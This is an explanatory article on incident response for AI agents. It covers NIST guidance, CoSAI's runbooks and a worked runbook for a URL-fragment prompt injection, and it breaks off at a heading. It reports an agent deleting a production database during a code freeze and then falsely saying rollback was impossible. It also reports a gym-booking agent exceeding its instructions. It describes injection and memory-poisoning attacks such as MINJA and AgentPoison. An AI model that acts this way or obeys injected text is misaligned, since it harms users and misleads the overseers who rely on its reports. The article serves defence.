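# Incident response for AI agents: runbooks, on-call duty and ownership in security operations

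## How incident response works, and what AI agents change

Incident response means detecting harm to an organisation's computer systems, stopping it, repairing the damage and learning from what happened. In most large organisations, a security operations centre (SOC) watches security alerts and handles incidents. SOCs developed their methods for human attackers and conventional software. Many organisations now also run AI agents, which read text from outside, hold credentials and act on live systems. A SOC therefore needs a way to respond when an attacker manipulates an agent and when an agent does damage with no attacker involved.

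### How an agent connects to a company's systems

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions towards a goal. The software puts the operator's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents into the model's input, and the model produces text. If that text requests a tool call, such as sending an email or querying a database, the software carries out the call and adds the result to the input. This cycle repeats until the task ends. Documents and tool results enter the same input as the operator's instructions, so an attacker can write a document that the model treats as a command. This attack is called prompt injection, and it is indirect when the hostile text arrives in a document, web page or tool result.

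An agent needs an identity that the company's other systems accept in order to make tool calls, and it proves that identity with secret keys or tokens. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend giving every agent its own identity and keys, and refusing access to any agent missing from a central register. Some commercial identity systems already support agents. Microsoft's system for managing company accounts, Entra, groups them under "blueprints", templates from which a company creates individual agent identities. An administrator can revoke a blueprint's permissions, read its sign-in and audit logs, or disable it.

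Logs like these reach the SOC through a SIEM, the system that collects and searches them. A companion system, SOAR, runs response steps automatically. An analyst can identify agents in the Entra logs but has to know which field to check. Microsoft records the creation of an agent identity as the addition of a "service principal", its general term for a software account, and marks the agent's involvement in a separate property. These records show that an agent signed in or that someone changed its permissions. The agent trace, which stores the agent's prompts, retrieved text, outputs and tool calls, shows what the agent read before it acted, but a company has the trace only if it chose to keep it.

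### A stolen password, from alert to review

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is Revision 3 of SP 800-61, the incident response guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt. For "incident", it uses the definition in US federal law. Under that definition, an occurrence is an incident if, without lawful authority, it harms or imminently threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. An occurrence is also an incident if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, law, security policy or acceptable-use rules. This second criterion does not require an attacker, although all seven of the guide's examples involve one.

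A runbook, which many organisations call a playbook, is a set of written steps for responding to one type of incident. On-call duty is the responsibility to answer urgent alerts during a set period, with the access and authority to act on them.

Suppose an employee types a password into a fake login page. That night someone signs in to the account from a country where the company has no staff, and the SIEM raises an alert. The on-call analyst opens the runbook for compromised accounts and calls the employee, who has not signed in since the afternoon. The analyst declares an incident and estimates its severity. An incident commander then directs the response and makes the decisions while the incident is open.

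Responders then move to containment, which means stopping further harm, even before anyone knows or fixes the cause. Microsoft offers buttons to revoke an account's active sessions, mark the account as compromised and force a password change. The password change is not enough on its own, because a service that has accepted a login issues a token, a digital pass that keeps the user signed in. IBM warns in its support instructions that a password reset cancels only the tokens that depend on the password. An intruder who holds another kind keeps their access until a responder revokes that token. Some teams delay containment so they can watch an intruder and gather evidence. Nelson and colleagues advise them to consult the legal department first, since the intruder may use the delay to reach other systems.

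Once the intruder is out, the responders work out what the account was used to open and preserve the logs. They look for the same signs on other accounts, because a superficial search can let the intrusion continue elsewhere. They delete anything the intruder left behind, such as a rule that forwards mail, and confirm the account works normally. If the law requires it, the company notifies customers or regulators. The last step is an after-action report on the incident, the response and the lessons.

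### From a circle to six functions

Responders have taught this sequence for decades. Trent (2026), in *We're Still Running 1990 Incident Response in a 2026 World*, traces it to the Morris worm of November 1988, a self-spreading program that knocked out a large share of the early internet. The training organisation SANS divided the work into six steps, and NIST later presented it as a cycle of four phases, in which lessons from one incident inform preparation for the next.

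In April 2025, Revision 3 of NIST's incident response guide replaced the circular model. Nelson and colleagues explain that when NIST published the previous revision in 2012, incidents were relatively rare and narrow, and a separate team usually dealt with each one in a day or two. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery can take weeks or months, so it is too late to wait until recovery ends before sharing lessons. The new model uses the six Functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Govern (strategy and policy), Identify (knowing the risks) and Protect (safeguards) cover broad preparation for incidents, while Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself. Lessons from all six can be added at any time to Improvement, a category within Identify.

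| Phase in the old circle | Functions in Revision 3 |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Detect, Identify (Improvement) |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover, Identify (Improvement) |
| Post-incident activity | Identify (Improvement) |

NIST lets organisations use whichever life cycle suits them, so the new model is optional. Revision 3 also leaves out most of its predecessor's detailed procedure, because technologies and environments vary too much for one static document. Organisations therefore have to rely more on their own runbooks, which Trent says have hardly changed. According to him, many still assume that a person reads an alert, isolates a machine, deletes a file and restores a backup. This is one practitioner's opinion, not a survey finding, but AI agents do make those assumptions less reliable.

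### The assumptions that agents strain

Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* lists four properties of AI systems that cause trouble for responders: gaps in the taxonomy of harms, severity that depends on context, ambiguous root cause, and missing telemetry (the signals a system records about its own operation). A more basic difference underlies all four. Conventional response assumes that the same input gives the same output, so an investigator can reproduce a failure by repeating the input that caused it, but an AI system may respond differently each time.

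The six agencies give three reasons why identical prompts can lead an agent to different actions: randomness in the model, differences in the rest of its input, and changes in the environment. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When the Playbook Breaks* that investigators have to reconstruct an incident from stored records, because running the malicious prompt again may produce nothing.

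The same randomness makes a repair hard to test. If an injection succeeds once in ten attempts and the fix does nothing, a single re-run still has a 90% chance of looking clean. If the runs are independent, the team needs 29 clean ones in a row before the chance of being misled drops below 5% (0.9 to the power 29 is about 0.047). Those runs also test only one wording, and an attacker can choose another. Microsoft therefore describes on its security blog a repair in three stages, each followed by a watch period: reduce active harm within the first hour by blocking known bad inputs or restricting access, extend the block to related variants over the next 24 hours, then fix the source over a longer period. Meghnagi and colleagues add a standing suite of tests for both attacks and legitimate behaviour, since a change to an agent's instructions or model can alter its behaviour in seemingly unrelated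 areas.

Conventional investigators also expect to find a fault in one place, although many conventional breaches have several causes, and Nelson and colleagues already ask for "underlying or systemic root causes" in the plural. AI agents add a component whose contribution to an incident is hard to inspect. In Microsoft's account, bad behaviour can emerge from a combination of training data, later adjustments to the model, retrieved documents and the user's input, and an investigation may narrow the list without isolating a defect. The six agencies describe a hypothetical case in which several agents share the job of approving payments and a wrong payment goes out. Each agent did a limited part, the logs are fragmented, and nobody can determine which component or design choice produced the error.

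AI agents also make it harder to tell an intruder from a legitimate user. In the password case, the sign-in came from the wrong country, and the analyst could phone the employee to check. But when an attacker manipulates a customer-facing chatbot into revealing another user's data, Meghnagi and colleagues point out, the network records just another successful request. In the agencies' scenario, an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The audit log records every action under a trusted identity. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using them. Asking the agent for an explanation is a poor substitute for phoning an employee, because agents can misrepresent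 their actions, as the agencies also warn.

The evidence may not be in the usual logs either. Standard monitoring covers network traffic, sign-ins, file changes and running programs. For AI systems, Meghnagi and colleagues set a minimum of what to log: prompts, outputs, tool calls, queries to the retrieval system, and the identity of the user or system behind each interaction. Abid and Nanda (2025), in *Quantifying AI Impact in Post-Compromise Incident Response*, add the model version, timestamps and any files produced. They also propose a score, which is the number of records an investigator can retrieve divided by the number needed for a full reconstruction. They call 80% or more near-complete, a threshold they chose themselves because no public benchmark existed. The score's weakness is that it weights all records equally. If each of their five types of record counts once, a company that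 lacked only the prompts and responses would score 80% without the material most likely to reveal an injection.

Keeping everything also has drawbacks. Prompts contain personal and confidential data, and many AI systems log little by default to protect privacy. Microsoft wants companies to settle the conflict between privacy and logging before an incident. Meghnagi and colleagues suggest treating the logs as a sensitive archive, with strict access controls and a limit on how long they are stored. The six agencies also describe agent logs as large, repetitive and loosely structured, so an investigator may not find the relevant line even when it was logged.

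Microsoft's other two properties affect triage, the early sorting of incidents by type and urgency. SOCs usually classify harm as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. A model that gives out dangerous instructions fits none of these well, so the incident is filed under "other", which has no runbook. Severity is also harder to judge, because a wrong answer about medicine matters more than one in a quiz. These examples concern what a model writes, but for an agent, the more useful measure is what it could have reached. Meghnagi and colleagues ask responders to count the documents, tools and downstream systems open to the compromised session, as well as the actions it took.

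In its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), Japan's AI Safety Institute identifies two gaps in NIST's guide, which it labels "unobservable" and "uncontrollable". (The Institute attributes the four phases to Revision 3, which presents them only as the previous model. This error has little effect on the analysis, since Revision 3 keeps detection and containment under other headings.) The Institute argues that conventional detection worked because the parts of a system stayed fairly fixed and designers could define abnormal behaviour in advance. An agent plans, calls outside services and updates its memory differently from task to task, and the step that went wrong may be anywhere in that process.

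The Institute's second gap is in deciding what to isolate. Responders are used to isolating a device, a server or an account. An agent's behaviour comes from a model, data and outside services together, so responders can isolate too little and let the harm continue, or too much and halt unrelated business. The Institute illustrates both gaps with a hypothetical warehouse. A planning agent reads an outside report that contains an indirect prompt injection and ships goods at night without authorisation. By the time staff notice, the goods have gone. The developer insists that the model is normal, the provider calls the command unexpected, and the investigation stalls. In the better version, the company has the agent's logs and can block the one faulty process while the rest of the warehouse keeps working.

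The scenario is an illustration and doesn't show how often this happens. The Institute also overstates how much AI updates itself during operation. In many deployed agents, the model stays fixed between releases, while the memory, retrieved text and connected services change. A company can record these and switch them off individually, so the Institute's advice to contain an agent at the level of a single connection, module or memory write is more feasible than its diagnosis suggests.

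### What carries over unchanged

Microsoft and the Japanese institute would both keep conventional incident response. The six agencies also advise organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks, since an agent is still software that runs on machines and communicates over networks. Microsoft lists four principles that carry over unchanged. One person is in command, who need not be the strongest technical expert. The team contains the incident before investigating it. Staff can raise an alarm early without fear of blame. The spokesperson states what the team knows, what it suspects and what it is doing about each.

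Containing an incident before investigating it is arguably more valuable with agents, because responders can do it without understanding the cause. Microsoft tests readiness by whether a team can carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident. Meghnagi and colleagues want responders to be able to cut an agent off from a single connected service in minutes, without redeploying the whole application. Responders need authority for these actions as much as they need tools. Nelson and colleagues expect an incident response policy to set out which roles may disconnect or shut down systems, and they note that decisions about critical services may rest with senior leadership. Trent argues for settling this beforehand, because a company that has to page its lawyers before it can disable a software account has "designed the approval for peacetime". Authority is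 harder to settle for agents because several teams have a claim to them, so many organisations draw up a table that assigns responsibility for each task.

### Three situations by cause

Damage done through an agent can come about in three ways, and each calls for a different repair.

An attacker may manipulate an agent without stealing its keys. The six agencies give two examples. In one, a phishing email carries instructions for an agent that monitors a mailbox. In the other, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because it has permission to. Issuing new keys would not fix the cause, since an agent with new keys may obey the same email if it reads it again. Responders have to find the hostile text, remove it, and check which other agents read it.

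An attacker may instead steal the agent's credentials and use them directly. This case most resembles a stolen password, and the main remedy is also to revoke the keys and issue new ones. That is harder when several agents share a key, because revoking it stops all of them. The model takes no part in the thief's requests, so they bypass any restrictions the company built into the agent's behaviour. If a database log contains requests under the agent's name that are missing from a complete agent trace, somebody else probably made them.

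An agent may also fail without an attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system, reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not undo the removal. The Directorate classes this as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intention. With no intruder to evict or hostile text to delete, responders reverse the agent's actions where possible, then change its permissions or instructions.

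Conventional procedure works least well in this last situation. The US cyber agency CISA wrote its federal incident runbook for "confirmed malicious cyber activity", and the gym booking would not qualify. Trent says a SOC analyst will tend to look for a sign of compromise, find none and close the ticket. He advises organisations to write down in advance what counts as an incident when there is no malware or intrusion, such as an unauthorised tool call or data leaving through an approved channel. Serious cases are called "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that breach the limits set for it, though neither its operator nor an attacker told it to.

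## A runbook for prompt injection: the Coalition for Secure AI's framework

When an attacker manipulates an agent through something it reads, responders have to find the hostile text and undo the agent's actions. A security team can write down the steps for much of this work beforehand. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS Open, published six sample runbooks in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). In July 2026 the framework was still the only incident response document on CoSAI's (2026) list of guidance, so its prompt injection runbook is a reasonable test of what a SOC can adopt ready-made.

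### What the framework asks for

CoSAI wants every runbook to have six fields: the type of incident, how to detect it, how to judge its severity and whom to notify, how to contain it, how to remove the cause and restore service, and a communication plan with pre-approved templates. A ransomware runbook would have the same fields. Only the evidence responders need and the components they can switch off are specific to AI.

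CoSAI lists twelve attributes to log as evidence. Most are records that Meghnagi and colleagues or Abid and Nanda also recommend, such as prompts, responses and tool calls. The list also includes the retrieved documents, a session number that lets an investigator match records from several services, and four measurements: the amount of text processed, the response time, the model's confidence, and drift, meaning a change in inputs or outputs over time. After an injection, the record of retrieved documents is probably the most useful, because it can link a strange action to the text that caused it. The confidence score is weaker evidence. CoSAI suggests that a very low score can indicate adversarial influence, but a model may follow a planted instruction as confidently as a real one.

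None of the twelve attributes covers what an agent writes to its memory, the notes it keeps from one session to the next. CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* (2025), the blog post that launched the framework, lists memory changes among the things to record. The post is the better guide here, because a tool log shows the notes an agent saves through a tool call but not those that some software saves automatically.

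Containment depends on how the company built the system. For a plain language model, CoSAI recommends filtering inputs and outputs and lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls randomness. If the model has memory, responders reset the memory, isolate the session and purge the conversation history. Many systems search a collection of documents and add the relevant passages to the model's input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). For these, responders quarantine the data source and check what the search returns. For an agent, they disable its tools and tighten its permissions. An agent with memory and RAG needs all of these measures.

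Some containment measures destroy evidence. A responder who purges the conversation history may delete the only copy of the hostile text, so CoSAI asks for forensic copies before containment, including a copy of the document index. Microsoft instead tells responders to contain first and investigate in parallel. Responders can satisfy both by starting with measures that stop the agent but leave its memory intact, such as disabling tools, revoking a token or suspending a session. They can then make the copies before resetting anything. They still have to work quickly, because AI infrastructure is "ephemeral, often unlogged", as CrowdStrike's head of incident response, James Perry, put it in a talk abstract for NIST (2026).

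### The injection runbook, step by step

CoSAI's injection runbook begins with a scan. A program searches user messages, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known patterns of attack text. If it finds nothing, the runbook ends. If it finds a match, the response depends on how the text got in:

- **User input:** suspend the session and have a person review the history of prompts.
- **Web content:** apply stricter checks to the retrieved documents, rank them again or remove content.
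- **Agent configuration:** take the agent offline and start a security review.

In every branch, the SOC then receives an alert with the agent trace, and the full details go into the SIEM or an internal register.

These branches match the attack routes in one of the framework's case studies, a summary of *Breaking the Prompt Wall*, which describes attacks on ChatGPT. In one attack, text hidden in a PDF biased an academic peer review. In another, a planted web page led the model to promote a fictional product. In the third, hidden instructions made a customised chatbot keep recommending one brand of shoes. All three attacks corrupted an answer, and none involved an agent sending email or changing a file. If the runbook was written with these cases in mind, that would explain why it covers bad text more thoroughly than bad actions.

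The problem is clearest in the web branch, which has the mildest response even though outside attackers often use a web page or document to hijack an agent. The response changes what the agent retrieves but doesn't suspend the session or disable any tools, so an agent that has already read the page can carry on with the attacker's task while the filter examines the source.

The user branch also covers uploaded files, which the case study counts as user input, so an employee who uploads a poisoned PDF in good faith loses their session. Ending the session is a sensible precaution, but the runbook has no step for finding other copies of the file, and a colleague may upload the same PDF an hour later.

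The search for known patterns can also miss an injection with new wording. Elsewhere in the framework, CoSAI asks for other ways to raise an alarm, such as user complaints and unusual patterns of use, but the injection runbook has no steps that start from them. If an employee reports that an agent sent a strange email and the scan finds nothing, the analyst reaches the end of the runbook with the report unresolved.

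### A format for people and machines

CoSAI says its samples follow CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations), a standard that lets organisations share runbooks and software carry them out. OASIS Open's *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, from November 2023, defines a runbook as a structured text file containing a description, a set of linked steps, and details of the people and systems involved. The file can also include digital signatures and rules for sharing.

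A step can run a command on a computer or give a person an instruction. It can also branch on a condition, repeat, run alongside other steps, or call another runbook. In outline, a step that tells an on-call engineer to disable an agent's email tool could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "action",
  "name": "Disable outgoing email",
  "owner": "identity--...",
  "agent": "individual--...",
  "commands": [
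    {
      "type": "manual",
      "command": "Turn off the agent's email tool"
    }
  ],
  "timeout": 600000,
  "on_success": "action--...",
  "on_failure": "action--..."
}
```

Here, "agent" means the person or program that carries out the command. The "owner" is the party responsible for the step. The timeout is in milliseconds, so the engineer has ten minutes. If that time runs out, the runbook moves to its failure step, which could page someone with higher privileges.

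CoSAI's injection runbook doesn't use most of these features, and it breaks the format in several places. Both of its branching steps have the type "decision", but the framework's table of step types has "if", "while" and "switch" instead, and OASIS Open allows no additions to its official list of step types. The runbook's overall type is "incident-response", which is not one of the eight types the framework lists. This is a smaller fault because OASIS Open permits new overall types unless a similar one exists, although "mitigation" is arguably similar.

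The file also omits the version of the standard, and its action steps lack the required commands and agent. It links steps with a field called "next_step", where CACAO uses "on_completion" or separate fields for success and failure. SOARCA, a tool that runs CACAO files, reads the standard fields, according to COSSAS's *Executable playbooks*. SOARCA would therefore have no link to follow from the injection runbook's first step. The framework's sample for poisoned training data comes much closer to the standard, with a version number, commands and correct links. The other four samples have the same "decision" steps as the injection runbook.

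In its launch post, CoSAI calls the runbooks "immediately usable by security operations teams". A person can read and follow the injection runbook, but software that enforces the standard would reject it. However, OASIS Open expects companies to modify most runbooks they receive, and it accepts some that only describe a sequence in general terms. A company would discover the format errors as soon as it tried to load the file, but missing steps are more dangerous because no software will report them.

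### The missing steps

The launch post also says that each runbook includes triage criteria and recovery procedures. But the injection runbook has no triage criteria, and its only recovery step is to filter or remove retrieved text. The table compares this runbook with what CoSAI asks for elsewhere in the framework.

| CoSAI's general advice | Injection runbook | Closest match in the other samples |
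|---|---|---|
| Judge severity | No criteria | Training-data poisoning: a fixed score of 75 out of 100 |
| Copy evidence before containment | Trace goes to the SOC after containment | Memory injection: a memory snapshot, also after containment |
| Replace keys and tokens | No step | Cloud credential theft: revokes them during containment |
| Analyse tool use | SOC receives the trace, with no instruction to follow up completed calls | Cloud credential theft: audits storage logs for stolen data |
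| Clean memory and document indexes | Can remove retrieved content | Memory injection and the two retrieval-poisoning samples |
| Test and approve before restart | No step | None |

The most serious omission is probably a step for completed tool calls, because suspending a session doesn't recall an email or reverse a payment. An experienced analyst who receives the trace may well check for such actions, but a runbook should not depend on the analyst remembering to do so.

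CoSAI could have filled several of the gaps with little new writing. CACAO has a step type for calling another runbook, so the injection runbook could pass cases with altered memory to the memory runbook and cases with exposed keys to the stolen-credentials runbook. A company that adopts the framework can add those links itself, but it would have to write the restart test from scratch.

### When the injected text outlasts the session

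A prompt injection can have effects that outlast the session. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, sorts attacks partly by where they persist. Closing the session ends an ordinary injection, but poisoned documents stay in an index, false notes stay in memory, and a misused access token works until someone revokes it.

CoSAI's case studies include MINJA, an attack on an agent's memory. The attacker needs no direct access to the memory and only talks to the agent as a user. The attacker's questions lead the agent to save to its memory a chain of reasoning that connects a chosen subject, such as a patient's ID number, to a false conclusion. When another user later asks about that patient, the agent retrieves the saved reasoning as an example and repeats it. An investigator who examines only the second user's session will find no attack in what that user typed.

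AgentPoison instead assumes an attacker who can place records in the agent's memory or document collection. The attacker also designs a short phrase that makes the agent retrieve those records. In CoSAI's summary of the experiments on three agents, the agents retrieved the planted records at least 82% of the time, and the whole attack succeeded at least 63% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by no more than 1%. The poisoned agent would therefore probably pass a routine quality test, because the test questions don't contain the phrase.

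Poison-RAG, an attack on recommendation systems, changes only the tags attached to items, not their titles or descriptions. In tests, it was easier to hide popular items than to promote obscure ones. A team that restores a document's original text but keeps its altered tags has not removed the attack. CoSAI's runbook for this case calls for removing the item from the index, having people review the tags, and then rebuilding the index.

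Attackers have also tried to plant lasting instructions outside of experiments like these. Microsoft (2026) reported "numerous real-world attempts" using specially crafted links, some of them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking such a link opens an AI assistant with a prefilled prompt that tells it to remember a company as a trusted or preferred source. In Microsoft's illustration, a chief financial officer clicks one of these buttons on a blog post. Weeks later, the officer asks the assistant to compare cloud providers, and it recommends the company that had the instruction planted.

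The biased recommendation in this example does modest harm compared with a stolen database. For incident response, the delay between the click and the recommendation matters more. If the company deletes agent traces after two weeks, it may still have the recommendation but no record of the click. Investigators should therefore date the attack from when the memory entry first appeared, and keep records of memory changes for at least as long as the memory lasts.

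### Microsoft's finance analyst

In a March 2026 blog post, Microsoft describes a different crafted link. A finance analyst receives an email with a link to an article on a trusted news site. The link ends with a # sign and an instruction to summarise the article as highly negative. Browsers use the part of a web address after the #, called the fragment, locally and do not send it to the website, so the article looks normal. When the analyst asks an AI tool for a summary, the tool copies the full address into the model's input, and the model treats the fragment as an instruction. The analyst receives a distorted summary despite having done nothing unsafe.

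Microsoft maps the scenario to five steps: find out which AI tools employees use, monitor their prompts, restrict their access, investigate and respond, and keep watching. Most of this is preparation, and only the fourth step covers the response itself. In that step, analysts correlate the tool's activity with web addresses and files, consult the audit logs, and block access or change permissions.

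The company in Microsoft's scenario has not approved the summariser, which can't send email or change files. A runbook for an agent has to cover tools that can do more. Suppose the company has approved the tool and connected it to the analyst's mailbox. It can send messages, keeps a memory, and saves summaries to an index that colleagues' agents also search. The hidden text instructs it to forward recent research notes to an outside address and to save this instruction to memory. The steps below extend the scenario to this case and follow its three remediation stages.

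The runbook should have more than one trigger. The on-call analyst opens it if a filter flags an instruction inside a web address or retrieved document, if an employee reports a summary that doesn't match its source, or if the agent takes an action that nobody requested soon after reading outside text. None of these proves an attack. In a separate guide to investigating its own AI products, published in June 2026, Microsoft (2026) treats even a positive result from its jailbreak detector as a potential signal, according to TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem*. The analyst can still disable the email tool immediately, because a false alarm does little harm and the step is easy to reverse.

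Severity depends on what the agent did, but the team won't know that at first. A cautious rule is to set the initial severity by the worst outcome the agent's permissions allow, then lower it as the records show what the agent did not do.

| Severity | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Low | A distorted answer, with nothing saved and no tool calls beyond the user's request |
| Medium | A changed memory or shared index, or access to files the task did not need |
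| High | A message or file sent outside the company, a changed business record, or an exposed credential |

This agent can send email, so the incident opens as high.

### The first hour

Microsoft advises teams to give each stage an owner, conditions for entering and leaving it, and triggers for escalation. The first stage begins when the analyst declares an incident.

1. **Stop the actions.** The on-call engineer disables the agent's email tool and its ability to write to files, memory and the shared index. The engineer also suspends the analyst's session but does not delete it.
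2. **Save the evidence.** Responders halt automatic deletion and copy the agent trace, the memory and the relevant part of the index. They record the model version and the agent's instructions, and they keep the original email.
3. **Revoke the credentials.** An administrator cancels the agent's tokens, including any that let it act for the analyst, and checks that a request with an old token fails.
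4. **Cut off the source.** The email team removes the message from other mailboxes and blocks the link. Responders stop other agents from using the affected part of the index.

The original email is important because the hidden instruction was in the link's fragment, which the news site never received. The site's server logs can't contain it, and a company's network logs may not either, but the full link should survive in the email and in the prompt. A network filter that receives only the rest of the address also has to either block the real article or let the malicious link through, so the team has to match the fragment in email, in the browser or in the agent's own software.

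The prompt may be harder to obtain than responders expect. The standard audit logs for Microsoft's Copilot assistant record who used it, when, and which files it consulted, but not the full text of prompts and responses. TechInformed reports that Microsoft directs investigators to separate tools for that text. An on-call analyst without access to those tools at night can establish that the assistant opened a file, but not why.

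Revoking the agent's credentials cuts off any token it has leaked and gives responders a second way to stop it if its tool settings fail to take effect. It does not remove the injection. Microsoft's *Create AI Incident Response Playbooks in Sentinel*, a page on its SIEM and SOAR product, recommends that companies automate responses such as revoking an agent's credentials and collecting its prompt history before deploying the agent. The page gives no detailed procedure, so each company has to establish which tokens its agents hold and who can cancel them.

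The team can leave this stage once the agent can no longer act, its old tokens have stopped working, and the copies open correctly. If anyone cannot complete a step within the hour, they escalate to a person who can shut down the whole service. After this stage, responders watch for new activity from the agent or the outside address.

### The next 24 hours

In the second stage, an investigator first lists every tool call the agent made after it read the link and compares each one with the log of the system that received it. The email server's log, for instance, shows whether a message left the company, even if the agent reported otherwise. The team marks each action as legitimate, reversed or irreversible. If research notes reached the outside address, the legal and communications staff need to know what the notes contained, since the company may have a duty to notify clients or regulators.

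The team then searches for related cases, for which Microsoft recommends automated pattern analysis. An exact search for the original fragment would miss paraphrases, so the team looks for any link whose fragment reads like a sentence, and for other emails from the same sender. It also lists every agent that read the link or used the summary. Responders who use an AI tool for this work should run it in isolation, because the evidence contains the attacker's instructions and, as CoSAI warns, forensic tools can also become targets.

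Deleting the whole memory is simple, but it also removes notes that people depend on. Selective deletion is safer when each note records its source and date, because responders can then remove whatever came from the link or from a later session that used it. If the notes have no such labels, the team should restore a copy of the memory from before the email arrived. For the index, responders delete the false summary and anything that other agents derived from it, correct any altered tags, and rebuild the affected entries. A search for the article should then return the original text and nothing from the summary.

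The false summary may also have reached people. The analyst may have quoted it in an investment note, and a colleague may have acted on the note. Computer logs won't record all of this, so the agent's owner has to contact the people who received the summary. In Microsoft's own scenario, the main harm is a decision based on false information, with no stolen data or damaged system.

The second stage ends when every completed action has a status, the search for variants finds no unexamined cases, and the cleaned memory and index pass inspection. The agent is still restricted at that point.

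### The lasting fix and the restart

The company should adopt one of the tools Microsoft recommends for removing fragments from web addresses before the model sees them. This closes the route this attacker used, but the same instruction would also work in the text of the article, and Microsoft's post mentions another attack that hid instructions in a calendar invitation for Google's Gemini. Filtering out the instruction's wording has a similar limit, because an attacker can rephrase it or use another language. For this reason, Microsoft calls lists of blocked inputs "a losing proposition as a permanent solution".

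With either filter, the model still receives instructions and outside text together. Dehghantanha reviewed evidence from 2023 to 2025 and found that cleaning inputs and marking outside text more clearly helped but were not yet reliable. Dehghantanha advises operators to assume that a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, and to use several layers of defence. Better models may follow such instructions less often, but a lower rate doesn't guarantee that the next attempt will fail.

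A more durable repair limits what a deceived agent can do. The summariser doesn't need to send email to summarise an article, so the company can remove that tool. If another task requires it, separate software can restrict the recipients or ask a person to approve each message once the agent has read outside text. Injected text can't override this check because the software applies it regardless of what the model has read. In September 2026, the CoSAI workstream behind the incident response framework also argued in a paper on access control that authorisation must happen outside the model.

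The team then has to test the repair, preferably against the attack's success rate before the repair. To measure that rate, engineers repeatedly run the original attack on an isolated copy of the agent with the old settings and dummy tools. Suppose it succeeds in 8 of 40 runs, or 20%. At that rate, if the repair were useless, the attack would have less than a 5% chance of failing in 14 independent runs in a row. But 40 runs give only a rough estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 9%, in which case the team needs 32 consecutive failed attacks.

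If no injection succeeds during testing, that is stronger evidence against a repair that did nothing than against one that only partly worked. If the change cuts the success rate from 20% to 2%, the agent will still pass all 32 runs about half the time, and an attacker who sends a hundred links could expect two to work. The team should also test what happens when an injection succeeds. Engineers can force the agent to request a forbidden email and confirm that the surrounding software blocks it. This check doesn't depend on how often the model follows an attacker's instructions, and a single failure is enough to stop the restart.

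The remaining tests should vary the wording of the injected instructions and place them in page text, documents and calendar entries as well as links. They should also include ordinary tasks, since a filter that removes every instruction from an email may remove the client's real request too. Engineers can then add these tests to the standing suite that Meghnagi and colleagues recommend.

The agent can be restarted in steps. It first returns with new credentials, the cleaned memory and read-only permission. If it behaves normally through a watch period, its owner can restore the other tools one at a time. The runbook should name the person who approves each step and state what would reverse it, such as one unrequested message or the return of a deleted memory entry. The length of the watch period depends on the agent's workload. An agent that reads a thousand documents a day will test the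 repair sooner than one that reads ten, so the closing condition should include a minimum amount of normal work as well as a number of days.

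## An agent that deleted a production database, and a test of automatic response

An agent can also do serious damage with no attacker involved, while working on a task its user gave it. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) presents a 2021 analysis by In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies. It covered 169 AI incidents reported in the media between 1988 and 2021, and about 95% of them involved no attacker. Few of those systems were agents in today's sense, but *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a newer collection from the security company Cyera, has 188 cases in which AI agents did damage with no attacker. A collection of cases can't show how often agents fail, but two deletions left enough public evidence to work out what a runbook needs.

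### Replit, July 2025

Replit runs a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, used it to build an app around a database of business contacts. By the ninth day the app had a production database, a live one with real records. Lemkin had declared a freeze, which meant the agent was not to change the code or the live system. According to SaaStr, the agent's instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters.

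The agent deleted the database anyway, including the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. When Lemkin asked whether it had done so without permission during the freeze, the agent answered yes and listed its actions, Tom's Hardware reported. It also wrote that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database.

That was false. In a post of 18 July that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. SaaStr calls the agent's statement deception but says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Without that information, the model may simply have produced a plausible answer. SaaStr says the answer nearly prevented the recovery.

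The agent could reach the live data because the app used one database for both development and production, which SaaStr admits it had not realised. The freeze existed only as text in the agent's input, and SaaStr found no way to enforce one on Replit's platform.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on X and called it "unacceptable". According to SaaStr, Masad announced within 72 hours that Replit would add separate databases for development and production, a one-click restore, and agent access to Replit's documentation. Replit also planned a mode in which users can discuss plans with the agent without risking code or data. SaaStr doubted that this mode amounted to a true freeze. The database separation was still in beta when Digital Watch published *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

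Replit says in its current documentation that the agent reads production data through a read-only copy. But it warns that publishing an update with database changes can require careful planning to avoid downtime or data loss. A mistake made in development can therefore still reach the live database if a person publishes it.

### PocketOS, April 2026

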